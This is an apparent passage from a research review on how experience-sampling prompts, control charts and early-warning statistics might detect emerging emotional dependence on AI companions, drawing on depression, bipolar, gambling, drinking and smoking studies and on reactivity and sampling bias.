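The first method researchers tried was to look for critical slowing down, a concept from the study of ecosystems and other complex systems. A system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. For example, someone close to a relapse who normally gets over an argument by lunchtime might still be upset in the evening. If depression works like this, people should start taking longer to recover from upsets while their average mood is still normal, which would be a very early sign of relapse.

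Researchers look for it in two statistics. Autocorrelation is the similarity between one answer and the next, and variance is how widely the answers spread. A simple model shows why both should rise:

departure from usual mood now = φ × departure at the last prompt + new disturbance

After three prompts, less than 1% of a disturbance is left if φ is 0.2 (0.2³), compared with 22% if φ is 0.6 (0.6³). At the higher value, new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so mood also swings more widely. In this model the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), so it is 50% larger at 0.6 than at 0.2.

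Wichers and Groot (2016), in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression*, reported the first direct evidence of this in one person. A 57-year-old man with a history of depression answered 1,474 prompts over 239 days, up to ten a day, while he gradually stopped taking venlafaxine. Neither he nor the researchers knew when the dose would start to fall. His depressive symptoms jumped around day 127. After removing slow trends in his average mood, the researchers calculated both statistics over a moving 30-day window and found that both rose before the jump. Wichers and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning signals based on momentary affect dynamics*, found the same in a second person, with the signals rising a month before the symptoms did.

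Two cases can't show how often these signals appear in people who stay well. The first man's dose was also falling from day 42 to day 98, so withdrawal from the drug could have changed his moods whether or not he was about to relapse.

### The same signals in people who stayed well

Larger studies included people whose symptoms didn't shift. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) collected their results in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*. The table shows results from four of these studies, with rising autocorrelation as the warning signal. The ranges come from different analysis settings.

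| Participants | Prompts | Shifts in symptoms | People without a shift | Shifts preceded by an alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults at risk | 1 a day, 183 days | 26 | 71 | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| Adults with bipolar disorder | 5 a day, 122 days | 15 | 9 | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| Adults in remission from depression | 5 a day, 122 days | 19 | 18 | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| Adults in treatment for depression | 5 a day, 122 days | 9 | 32 | 44% | 27% |

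Among the young adults, the alarm was no more common before a shift than in people who had no shift, so it did not help predict one. It worked best in the people in remission, who were coming off antidepressants. The full report on them, *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, shows that signals were clearly more common in people who relapsed, but preceded only 32.9% of relapses when averaged over different versions of the analysis and counting both statistics.

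The last row shows the effect of monitoring several emotions at once. In *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals in individuals receiving treatment*, a study of sudden improvement, autocorrelation rose in at least one of four groups of emotions in 89% of the people whose symptoms shifted and in 62.5% of the others. If each group of emotions independently gives a false alarm in 27% of people, 72% of people will get at least one.

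Helmich and colleagues give several reasons why the signals might be missing. A bereavement can push someone into depression without any earlier loss of stability. Symptoms can also creep up gradually, with no tipping point. Even when recovery slows down, the slowing may show in an emotion the study didn't ask about. Participants may also start using a narrower range of the answer scale as the months go by, which hides the rise in variance. The signals are unreliable in nature too, and Helmich and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 ecosystems in which the signals preceded only 13% of transitions.

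*Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (Cui, Olthof and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that some studies used methods that don't fit the theory. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a missing signal can always mean that the researchers measured the wrong thing. Critical slowing down was appealing because it was supposed to work without detailed knowledge of how a disorder develops. If researchers need that knowledge to apply it properly, it's a poor choice for AI dependence, because they know much less about that than about depression.

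### How a control chart works

The control chart, a simpler method that applies the statistical process control described earlier, checks whether a person's average has moved beyond a limit based on a stable baseline period. The version that has worked best on answers to prompts uses an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent answers the most weight and older ones progressively less.

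Suppose someone rates their restlessness every day from 0 to 100. During the baseline, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 10. After that, the chart updates a running average each day:

new average = λ × today's rating + (1 − λ) × previous average

The weight λ determines how quickly the average responds. With λ = 0.2, today's rating counts for a fifth. The formula for the limit, which Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) give in standardised form in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, is:

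limit = mean + *L* × standard deviation × √(λ / (2 − λ))

*L* determines how cautious the chart is. With *L* = 3, the limit is 20 + 3 × 10 × √(0.2/1.8) = 30. If the ratings now rise to 35 and stay there, the average crosses the limit at the fifth report:

| Report | Rating | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 35 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 35 | 28.9 |
| 5 | 35 | 30.1 |

A single rating of 35 would raise the average only to 23, and it would then drift back towards 20. The chart therefore signals after a run of moderately bad days but not after just one. With a smaller weight, the chart can detect smaller lasting changes but takes longer to detect large ones.

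### Why real answers are harder

Ratings usually vary from day to day. If the five ratings were 45, 30, 25, 40 and 35, their mean would still be 35, but the chart's average would be 29.9 after the fifth report and would give no alarm that day. Noise can also set off the alarm too early. Two bad days with ratings of 55 and 45 would raise the chart's average to 30.6, even if the person recovered within days. Researchers therefore often trim extreme ratings to three standard deviations from the baseline mean. Here, that would reduce the 55 to 50 and keep the chart's average just below the limit, at 29.8.

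Correlated answers are a bigger problem, because the formula for the limit assumes that each day's rating is independent of the last. Suppose half of any departure from the mean carries over to the next day. A stable person's running average then varies about 1.5 times as much as the formula assumes, and it is above the limit on about 2.5% of days instead of 0.1%. Researchers could raise the limit to about 35, but then a lasting rise to 35 would cross it only when random variation pushed the average higher. *Forecasting the onset of depression with limited baseline data only* (Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2024) recommends averaging all of a day's prompts into one score, which reduces the correlation.

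The baseline also has to be long enough. Schat and colleagues recommend at least 50 days, whereas a typical experience sampling study collects seven or fewer. With seven independent days, the estimated mean in the example would typically be off by about 4 points. If it were 4 points too low, the limit would be 26 instead of 30, and false alarms would be much more common. Schat and colleagues tried making up for missing baseline days with data from other healthy people. This made the chart more sensitive, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so the extra correct alarms came with extra false ones.

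### Control charts and people coming off antidepressants

After a pilot with seven patients, *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) tested the chart on 41 people coming off antidepressants, 22 of whom relapsed. Participants answered five prompts a day for four months. The researchers used the first 28 days as each person's baseline and monitored one item, "I feel restless", because anxiety and tension often precede depression.

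The chart gave an alarm for 15 of the 22 people who relapsed (68%) and for 5 of the 19 who stayed well (26%). Two further analyses of the same 41 people, by overlapping research teams, tried different measures:

| What the chart monitored | Relapses with an alarm (of 22) | False alarms (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Restlessness | 15 | 5 |
| Worry and negative thoughts about oneself | 18 | 8 |
| Stress, irritation and restlessness combined | 10 | 2 |
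| How much emotions and negative thinking varied | 5–8 | 0–3 |

The second and third rows come from *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023), and the last from *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024). The measures that detected more relapses also gave more false alarms. All the percentages are imprecise because the studies had so few participants. For restlessness, the 95% intervals are about 47% to 84% for relapses detected and 12% to 49% for false alarms.

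The lead times are the most encouraging result. Of the 15 alarms for restlessness, 12 came at least a week before the relapse and 10 at least a month before. A month would be enough time to see a doctor or slow the tapering. But seven relapses had no alarm, so only 10 of the 22 people who relapsed (45%) would have had a month's warning.

Some of these early warnings may also have occurred by chance. Smit and Snippe chose settings that would give a stable person a false alarm about once every 318 days on average. They monitored people for about 94 days after the baseline, so roughly 26% of stable people should have had an alarm by chance, which matches the 5 out of 19 who did. People who relapsed could also have had chance alarms, including long before the relapse. Helmich and colleagues note that it's unclear whether a warning one or two months ahead should count as correct.

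False alarms also accumulate over time. With the same settings, about two-thirds of stable people would have at least one within a year, which could be a nuisance to people who use a companion for years.

The baseline also had problems. Participants were already reducing their medication during those 28 days, so some may have been getting restless before the monitoring began, which would have raised their limits. Others may have rated themselves unusually high at the start. The chart detected a *fall* in restlessness in 11 of the 19 people who stayed well and in all seven people whose relapse it missed. Smit and Snippe also left out anyone with less than six weeks of answers before a relapse, which excludes the fastest relapses.

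The results are still better evidence than the usual search for patterns after the fact, because Smit and Snippe published their analysis plan in advance and repeated a method from the pilot. However, they applied the chart to existing data, so nobody received a warning. A trial in which people received warnings would show whether they could do anything useful with them.

Schreuder and colleagues have since tried to make the charts more accurate by accounting for context. People tend to feel worse on days with an unpleasant event and better at weekends, so the researchers compared each day with similar days in the baseline. In simulations, this brought warnings forward by up to 16 days when events had strong effects and depression had a weak one. It didn't reduce false alarms, and it made them more common when the simulated record of events contained mistakes. For AI users, a service outage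 or a breakup would be worth recording in the same way. Researchers would have to decide, though, whether distress during an outage is context to remove or what they want to detect.

### Phone data against people's own reports

Research on bipolar disorder has compared prompts with data that phones collect automatically, much like the choice between prompts and usage logs. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) applied control charts to a year of location data from 28 patients, who had 26 depressive and 20 manic episodes. Clinicians interviewed the patients every two weeks to establish when each episode began. The time patients spent in each place was the best indicator of both kinds of episode, but no movement measure reliably predicted an episode or detected a current one.

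Guth and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of the same patients by Ludwig and colleagues. Patients' reports of their own mood were better than phone data at identifying current episodes, but neither was good at detecting the two weeks before an episode. Limits based on each patient's own baseline did no better than standard clinical cutoffs, so building a baseline for everyone may not always be worth the extra work. *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse*, which looked for critical slowing down in smartphone data, found that even the best predictors fell short of the accuracy set in advance as clinically useful.

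This supports asking people how they feel, although a chatbot log could be more informative than GPS because it records the activity a person may be becoming dependent on.

The tapering studies also don't establish how often people need to answer. In *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states*, the results were less robust with fewer reports a day, which suggests that five prompts were better than one or two. But the weekly depression questionnaire helped define relapse, so the researchers couldn't fairly test whether it would have given an earlier warning than the prompts. That comparison matters most for deciding between experience sampling and an occasional survey.

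### When dependence is rare, most alarms are wrong

In the tapering study, 15 of the 20 people with a restlessness alarm relapsed. The alarms looked trustworthy because relapse was common, occurring in more than half of the 41 participants. Dependence would probably be much rarer among AI users, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose that 3% of users become dependent over some period, instead of the 5% assumed earlier, and that a method again has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate (a specificity of 90%). For 1,000 users:

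| | Become dependent | Don't become dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No alarm | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 alarms are correct, or about one in five. In general, if *p* is the share who become dependent,

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + false alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

This method would be considerably more accurate than any of the charts in the tapering study. With the restlessness chart's 68% sensitivity and 26% false alarm rate, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. At 80% sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 2.5% for half of the alarms to be correct.

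An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example, the risk is 3% across all users, 20% among those flagged and 0.7% among the rest. A researcher with time for 121 interviews would find 24 future cases by interviewing the flagged users, compared with about four by choosing users at random. The alarm would be a sensible way to choose whom to interview, but it would not justify telling all 121 people that they are becoming dependent on their AI, or cutting off their access, since most of them would not become dependent.

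### Gambling and gaming

Gambling research is closer to AI dependence in one respect, because companies log what people do from their first day. *Online Problem Gambling* describes Braverman and Shaffer's analysis of 530 sports bettors' first month on a betting site. They identified a high-risk group from how much, how often and how variably people bet, and 70% of that group later closed their accounts or asked the company to exclude them. But people close betting accounts for many reasons, and without the percentage for the other bettors, we can't tell how much the early data improved the prediction.

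*Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* cites evidence that even the first seven days of account data can predict later high-risk gambling. A chatbot platform could test whether the same is true of its users with records it already has. But these studies define high-risk gambling by betting patterns, so they use past behaviour to predict more of the same behaviour. An equivalent study of companions would predict heavy use, which isn't the same as dependence.

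Logs are less accurate when checked against people's own accounts of their problems. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, matched the records of 1,287 online casino players with their answers to a questionnaire about gambling problems. The better of their two models ranked a randomly chosen problem gambler above a randomly chosen other player 73% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models identified people who already had a problem, so the study didn't test detection of onset.

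Studies of gaming don't provide one at the level of individuals either. *The directionality of anxiety and gaming disorder* followed young Australians for 12 months and found that anxiety and the frequency of gaming each weakly predicted later gaming disorder symptoms, but the two combined predicted them better. The same combination would be worth checking in AI users, since someone who chats a lot and is also anxious may be at more risk than either fact alone suggests. Killer, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological momentary assessment in internet gaming disorder*, did use prompts, but for one week, with 29 young men who already had a diagnosis and 26 who didn't.

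### What carries over to AI dependence

The control chart should also work for dependence on AI companions. It needs only a number that people can report repeatedly, such as their urge to chat or how upset they would be without the AI. It can also detect gradual change, which is probably how dependence usually develops. Even in depression, Smit and colleagues judged only 10 of the 33 relapses sudden and 14 gradual; the rest were unclear. In the earlier example, if ratings climb from 20 by half a point a day instead of jumping, the running average trails them by about 2 points and crosses the limit on day 24, when the rating is 32. The warning is slower but still comes before the rating reaches 35.

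This works only if the baseline ends before the climb begins, which often won't be true for people who already use an AI. Suppose researchers recruit the same person on the first day of the climb and use the next 28 days as the baseline. The baseline mean is then about 27 and the standard deviation about 11, so the limit is 38. If the ratings level off at 35, the chart will probably not signal a change, although the person's need for the AI has risen by 15 points. User A from the first example, whose distress was high all along, would never trigger an alarm either.

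Recruiting people before they start using a companion causes the opposite problem. Someone who barely knows the AI might rate their distress at losing it at 0 or 1 out of 10 for weeks. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit would be 1, and two days of answering "2" would set off the alarm. That change would be statistically unusual but too small to matter in practice. Researchers would need to set a minimum size for the change, and perhaps start the baseline a week or two after the first chat. Borrowing a baseline from other users, as Schat and colleagues did, could help with people who are already attached, but it would also flag those who have always felt strongly about everything.

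It's also unclear what to monitor. Depression researchers had some idea which feelings come first, partly because people who had relapsed before could describe them. Most people who become dependent on an AI will have no earlier episode to describe, and nobody has established whether the urge to chat, the preference for AI over friends, or the distress at being without it appears first.

The lack of an agreed diagnosis for AI dependence is harder to work around. Smit and colleagues could compare their weekly questionnaire with the raters' judgement, and the two agreed very well on whether someone had relapsed (κ = 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether the change was sudden or gradual (κ = 0.49). Questionnaires for AI dependence have no comparable standard to be checked against. If a chart gives an alarm and the interviewer finds nothing, the alarm may be false, or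 the interviewer may be using a poor definition. Researchers would have to agree on criteria for dependence, and show that different interviewers apply them consistently, before they could meaningfully measure the accuracy of any warning system.

They would also need many more people. The Dutch project WARN-D shows roughly what this involves. According to *Optimizing the frequency of ecological momentary assessments using signal processing*, it follows about 2,000 students for two years, using daily and weekly surveys, and excludes those with moderate or severe depression at the start. Its protocol, *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, says it "remains to be seen" which signals will predict depression. If a study of the same size recruited people shortly before or after their first chats with a companion, and 3% became dependent, it would contain about 60 cases, nearly three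 times the 22 relapses behind the best evidence from depression.

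## How repeated questions can change the behaviour being studied

Someone who answered five prompts a day for a year would be asked about their AI companion 1,825 times. Being asked that often could change how much they rely on it, an effect called reactivity. Researchers would then partly be measuring the influence of their own study. Reactivity is a bigger problem for detecting the onset of dependence than for a one-off survey, because a gradual change caused by the prompts looks the same as one caused by the AI.

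### How a prompt could change reliance on an AI

Prompts remind people of the companion. A user who hasn't thought about it all afternoon may start to feel an urge to chat when asked how strong that urge is. Prompts can have a similar effect on far more serious thoughts. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had answered prompts about suicidal thoughts over a long period. Some said the prompts had occasionally triggered or intensified such thoughts, though the researchers found no evidence that prompts had triggered suicidal actions.

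Prompts also bring people back to their phones. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues interviewed 50 students after two weeks of prompts. One student, who normally tried to avoid their phone, disliked having to pay attention to the one the study had lent them. Participants who answer on their own phones can open the companion app as soon as they finish.

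Repeated questions could also lead people to use the AI less. Someone who reports opening it for comfort four times in one day may decide to cut down. The questions can also suggest that chatting is a problem. After being asked 20 times whether they tried to stop, people may start to wonder whether they should. They might then chat less but describe themselves as more dependent.

Answering can also become automatic. In the interviews, 28 of the 50 students said they had answered more out of habit as the study went on, and one said they knew roughly what they usually put. A companion user who has always picked 2 may keep picking it after the true answer becomes 4.

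| What the prompts do | Time spent with the AI | Reported dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Remind people of the companion | Rises | Rises |
| Bring them back to the phone | Rises | Rises later, if the extra chats create a need |
| Encourage self-monitoring | Falls | Falls, perhaps after a rise as people notice their habits |
| Suggest that their use is a problem | Falls | Rises if they relabel their habits, falls if they are embarrassed |
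| Make answers automatic | No change | Stays near the usual answer, which hides a real rise |

These effects could cancel out in a group average, so an unchanged average doesn't prove that the prompts were harmless.

### Small effects on mood

Eisele and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to three, six or nine prompts a day, each with 30 or 60 items. Over 14 days, average positive mood fell from 4.74 to 4.63 on a seven-point scale, or 2%. Average awareness of one's emotions fell from 3.76 to 3.49, or 7%. Negative mood and rumination didn't change significantly. Neither the number of prompts nor the length of the questionnaire significantly affected any of these averages.

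In the interviews, however, 32 of the 50 students said the study had made them more aware of their emotions. Eisele and colleagues suggest that awareness may have jumped at the first prompts and then returned to normal, or that students were remembering a few striking moments. Either way, asking participants afterwards whether the prompts changed them isn't a reliable check.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke, 2024), 313 students received three or nine prompts a day for a week. Average mood didn't change. Students became slightly more certain of what they were feeling (by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale), but the increase was not significantly larger with nine prompts than with three.

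Neither experiment had a group without prompts. If three prompts a day already produce the full effect, comparing three with nine will show no reactivity.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Ottenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Conner and Reid in which people rated their happiness one, three or six times a day. Frequent reporting was associated with rising happiness in people low in depression or neuroticism, but not in people high in them. Eisele and colleagues found no such pattern. They suggest the difference may be due to the questionnaires, since Conner and Reid asked only about happiness, while Eisele and colleagues asked about many subjects. Five questions all about an AI companion would be closer to Conner and Reid's design, so mixing them with questions about other subjects may be safer.

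### Drinking, smoking and other behaviour

*The observer in the Pocket* (Allmeta, 2026), a dissertation on monitoring what people eat, includes a meta-analysis of whether digital questions and trackers change health behaviour. The effects ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 standard deviations, though it could pool only seven studies. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, where dependence scores had a standard deviation of 0.73, effects of this size would be 0.04 to 0.20 points. The trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.1 points between chatbots, so the effect of repeated questions could be as large as the effects researchers are looking for.

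Physical activity and drinking changed when people recorded them, but there was no firm evidence that diet did. Allmeta then followed 82 people for eight days and did find reactivity in diet, mainly in how much fruit and vegetables they ate and hardly at all in snacking. People may find it easier to add a good habit than to suppress an old one. If so, prompts might get a companion user to phone a friend more often without stopping them from opening the app at midnight.

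For drinking, Wright, Dietze and colleagues (2018), in *Mobile Phone-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention to Reduce Young Adults’ Alcohol Use*, compared prompts with no contact at all. They randomly assigned 269 young Australians who drank heavily to one of three groups: prompts with advice, prompts alone, or nothing for 12 weeks. The prompts came every hour on up to six nights out. Participants reported how much they drank on their heaviest recent occasion:

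- With prompts alone, the average fell from 13.8 to 11.8 drinks.
- With no contact, it fell from 12.3 to 11.6.

Drinking fell by 1.3 more drinks with prompts, but the changes in the three groups did not differ significantly. The prompted group also drank more at the start, so its drinking had more room to decrease.

People in treatment may react more strongly. *Optimizing internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for alcohol misuse*, a trial protocol, describes an earlier experiment at an outpatient clinic for substance use. Patients who had brief, infrequent follow-up interviews were drinking more after 12 months than patients who had longer or more frequent ones. One proposed explanation is that talking about their drinking makes people see how serious it is and want to change. By the same reasoning, prompts would reduce chatting mostly among companion users who already worry about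 it. Reactivity can also increase a behaviour. Ottenstein and colleagues cite studies in which alcohol use and misuse of prescription drugs increased.

Smoking research shows why an objective measure helps. *Evaluating reactivity to ecological momentary assessment* randomly assigned 96 smokers to prompts in the week before they quit, prompts in the week after, or no prompts. Biological tests showed no difference between the groups in how many had stopped smoking after 7 or 28 days. The groups did differ on some of the 20 self-report scales of withdrawal, mood and motivation. Each scale was used three times, so about three of the 60 comparisons would be significant by chance. Even so, a study with only self-reports could have concluded that prompts affected quitting.

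*An experimental investigation of reactivity to ecological momentary assessment frequency among adults* (McCarthy, Minami and colleagues, 2015) compared one prompt a day with six over four weeks in people trying to quit smoking. According to Ottenstein and colleagues, the number of prompts didn't affect how the desire to smoke changed. They also report that it didn't affect how pain changed in a trial where patients with chronic pain answered zero, three, six or twelve prompts a day.

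Phones' own records could provide the objective measure of technology use. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, Bilston, Daniels and colleagues (2026) asked young adults for screenshots of their screen-time records before and after a week of three daily prompts about social contact. They combined the two records of total screen time into one average per person. Comparing the records instead could show whether phone use changed during a week of prompts, though researchers would need an unprompted group to tell whether the prompts caused the change.

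### When the answers change but the person doesn't

Scores can drift even if the prompts have no effect on dependence. People sometimes report more distress the first time they answer a questionnaire than they do later, for no apparent reason, which is called initial elevation. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, 2026), a review of data quality, cites four studies that found a small to medium effect, as well as some competing evidence. Eisele and colleagues looked for the effect and found no sign of it in mood on the first day or at the first prompt. Initial elevation might explain part of the fall in loneliness in De Freitas and colleagues' control group, who had no chatbot. In an onset study, it could hide a real increase during the first days with a companion.

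The meaning of an answer can also change. Suppose a user rates the distress of losing the AI for an evening at 8 out of 10, then finds a three-day outage much worse. The user may now rate the same evening 5, because 10 has come to mean something more extreme.

Participants also get faster. In the experiment by Eisele and colleagues, the time per item fell from 4.4 to 3.4 seconds. Participants may speed up through habituation, because they know the questions and need less time to read them, or through fatigue, because they are tired of the study and put in less effort. Habituation is mostly harmless, but fatigue makes the answers worse.

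Researchers can try to distinguish them by checking whether reported mood still changes with events. If people have stopped paying attention, a pleasant event should make less difference to the mood they report. Eisele and colleagues found that this link weakened for positive mood but not for negative mood, so fatigue may have played some part.

The variance of each student's positive mood ratings also fell by 26% over the two weeks, which is a 14% fall in the standard deviation. If researchers used the more scattered early answers to set a control chart's alarm limit at three standard deviations, that limit would equal about 3.5 standard deviations by the end, and they would miss more real changes.

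Careless answering means responding without paying enough attention to the question. Researchers can catch some of it with items that tell participants which answer to choose, or by looking for impossibly fast answers. In one study that Stone cites, the share of very fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over a week with 49 questionnaires.

It's less clear which study designs make people careless, because two analyses of the same student experiment disagree. In the earlier one, *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues found that 60-item questionnaires were more of a burden than 30-item ones and produced fewer and poorer answers, while more frequent prompts did no harm. In *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design on careless and insufficient responding*, Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues used the time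 students spent on each screen to identify careless answers. According to the summary of a CREATE seminar at the University of Oslo, they found that more frequent prompts led to more carelessness, which also grew faster from day to day, and that questionnaire length made no difference. The earlier analysis relied on students' own reports and four hidden checks per person, so it may have missed subtler carelessness.

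Both results favour short questionnaires and no more prompts than necessary. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* also found that longer questionnaires reduced the variation in people's answers, while more frequent prompts did not. Varying the order of the items may help too. Eisele and colleagues always used the same order, and students learned it. Guingrich and Graziano shuffled the items in every survey of their Replika trial.

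Allmeta recommends treating the first days of a study as a burn-in period and examining those answers separately. This is easy with people who have used a companion for years, but with new users, discarding the first week would remove the period in which attachment may be forming fastest.

### Questions asked by a chatbot

Researchers can now have a language model ask the questions. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested an app in which 33 people recorded their emotions for a week using rating scales, written reflections or a conversation with a language model. People can express more in a conversation than on a scale. Participants chose the format themselves, so the study can't show whether talking to the model changed how they felt.

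Using a chatbot to ask the questions is risky in research on emotional dependence. If a participant reports a bad evening and the chatbot replies that this sounds hard, the participant has received emotional support from an AI. Six two-minute conversations a day would add up to 12 minutes, more than twice the average daily chatting time in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The study could create some of the dependence it was supposed to detect, or it could satisfy a need that participants would otherwise have taken to their own companion.

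Putting the questions inside the companion app, as Deng and colleagues did with their mood ratings, causes other problems. People have to open the app to answer, which is awkward for anyone trying to use it less. Those who delete it drop out of the study when they might have the most to report. During an outage, the questionnaire is unavailable too, so researchers can't measure distress at losing access to the companion. And if the companion itself asks how much the user needs it, some users will give the answer they think it wants to hear.

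Researchers would avoid most of this by sending fixed questions through text messages or a separate app and not replying to the answers. If they want the detail of a conversation, they could randomly assign half of the participants to a chatbot interviewer and half to fixed questions, and compare how much each group uses their AI companions.

### An experiment that varies the number of prompts

A randomised experiment could estimate how much prompts change reliance on AI. Suppose researchers recruit 1,200 companion users and install software that records how long they spend in every AI app. After two weeks of recording, they randomly assign 400 people to each of three groups for eight weeks:

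- six prompts a day
- one prompt a day
- no prompts, only the surveys at the start and end

Everyone fills in the same dependence questionnaire at the start and end, and the software keeps running throughout. With 400 people per group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Detecting 0.06, the smallest effect in the meta-analysis, would take about 4,400 people per group.

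The final questionnaire alone can't provide a fair comparison, because by then one group will have answered similar questions up to 336 times, while another will be seeing them for only the second time. A difference in scores could mean that the groups differ in dependence, or just that they have come to answer differently. The experiment therefore also needs logs from the software, which counts minutes in the same way for everyone. Participants may use AI less because they know the software is running, but this applies to all three groups.

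| Final dependence, compared with the group without prompts | Logged use, compared with the group without prompts | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Little reactivity on average |
| Higher | Higher | Prompts increased reliance, by reminding people or bringing them to the phone |
| Lower | Lower | Prompts helped people cut back |
| Higher | Same | People noticed or relabelled their habits, or came to need the AI more without chatting more |
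| Lower | Same | People answered differently, or came to need the AI less without chatting less |
| Same | Higher or lower | Prompts changed a habit but not the need behind it, or the questionnaire missed the change |

The fourth and fifth rows are the hardest to interpret because, as with user B, need can change while logged use stays the same. Clinical interviewers who don't know which group a person was in could help distinguish a change in need from a change in how the person answers questions.

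Comparing all three groups would also show whether the number of prompts matters. Suppose people without prompts use AI for 30 minutes a day, while those prompted once a day and those prompted six times a day both use it for 36. Being asked at all would then change behaviour, and sending fewer prompts wouldn't help. If the figures were instead 30 minutes without prompts, 31 with one a day and 36 with six, a daily diary would barely change behaviour.

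Even if the average change in use is the same with and without prompts, researchers should check how much the changes vary between people. Suppose that without prompts, changes in daily use have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. If prompts make half of the people chat ten minutes more a day and the other half ten minutes less, the average stays the same but the standard deviation rises to about 18 minutes.

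A fourth group could get six prompts a day about something unrelated. *Effectiveness of an Ecological Momentary Intervention for Reducing Risky Alcohol Consumption*, the protocol for another drinking trial, describes a group like this, which is asked about social contact and sitting. If AI use rose equally with both kinds of prompt, the cause would probably be picking up the phone rather than the questions about AI. For companion users, questions about the weather or background noise would be safer, because questions about social contact could remind them that they are lonely.

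Even this experiment couldn't show whether prompts change how many people become dependent. At the 3% rate assumed earlier, each group of 400 would contain only about 12 new cases, too few to compare.

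## Who joins, who answers and who drops out

If about 12 people in a group of 400 will become dependent, losing even four or five of them could change the result. Some people who will become dependent never join a study. Others join but ignore the prompts when their answers would have shown a change, or leave before the end. All studies of daily life lose people in these ways, but the losses are harder to deal with here because needing an AI could affect whether someone joins, answers or stays.

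### Finding people before they depend on an AI

Existing companion users are easy to find, but many of them may already be past the onset of dependence. For their Character.AI follow-up, Zhang and colleagues accepted only people who had used the platform for more than a month. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) recruited experienced role-play users through Facebook and Reddit and excluded newcomers to avoid learning and novelty effects. Excluding newcomers is sensible in a study of ordinary use, but a study of onset has to cover people's first weeks with a companion.

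Long-term users are also overrepresented among current users. Suppose 100 people start using a companion every month, and 80 quit after a month while 20 continue for two years. At any time there are about 80 short-term users and 480 long-term ones (20 from each of the past 24 months). Long-term users are 20% of those who start but 86% of those a researcher could recruit. If dependence makes people stay, a survey of current users will overestimate how often beginners become dependent. It will also miss anyone who became dependent quickly and managed to quit.

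Researchers can assign newcomers a chatbot and observe them from the first day, but most of these people may never become dependent on it. Some have also used companions before, as had 28.5% of participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang and colleagues.

A sample of the general public contains people at every stage, including those who turn to a general-purpose chatbot for comfort without thinking of it as a companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a British trial, found that people who sought companionship or emotional support from AI used general-purpose assistants (68%) far more often than products designed for companionship (5%). Recruiting only through companion apps would miss most of them. Heavy AI users were also much more likely than others to seek such support, so an onset study could recruit extra heavy users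 while still including the rest of the population.

Screening on recruitment websites also limits who can join. Guingrich and Graziano offered their Replika trial only to Prolific users with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. Such people probably answer surveys reliably, but someone who stays up late talking to a chatbot and misses deadlines would be less likely to qualify.

Age limits also exclude teenagers. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, yet the British trial and the MIT and OpenAI trial accepted only adults. Studies that do include teenagers usually need a parent's permission, which gives those who hide a chatbot relationship from their parents a good reason not to join.

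Safety rules can also exclude people at higher risk. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who had a previous diagnosis or was in psychiatric treatment, but 33 of their 102 participants still started with moderate or high depression scores. The rule was therefore better at excluding people who had sought help than people who were struggling.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have a mental health diagnosis, and 10% of them become dependent, compared with 2% of the other 800. There would be 36 cases, 20 of them among people with a diagnosis. A study that excluded those people would find 16 cases among 800 users, or 2% instead of 3.6%. Excluding them may still be right if the study can't offer proper support, but readers shouldn't take its results as reassurance about the people it left out.

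### Prompts that arrive during a chat

Participants who join still miss some prompts. At 80% compliance, the missing answers can be harmless or a serious problem, depending on which prompts people miss. If a flat battery is the only cause, the remaining answers are a fair sample of the day. If people miss more prompts in the morning, researchers can give the remaining morning answers more weight, as long as those answers are typical of mornings. Statisticians call the second case "missing at random", which is a confusing name because the gaps follow a pattern that depends on something the researchers know, in this case the time of day.

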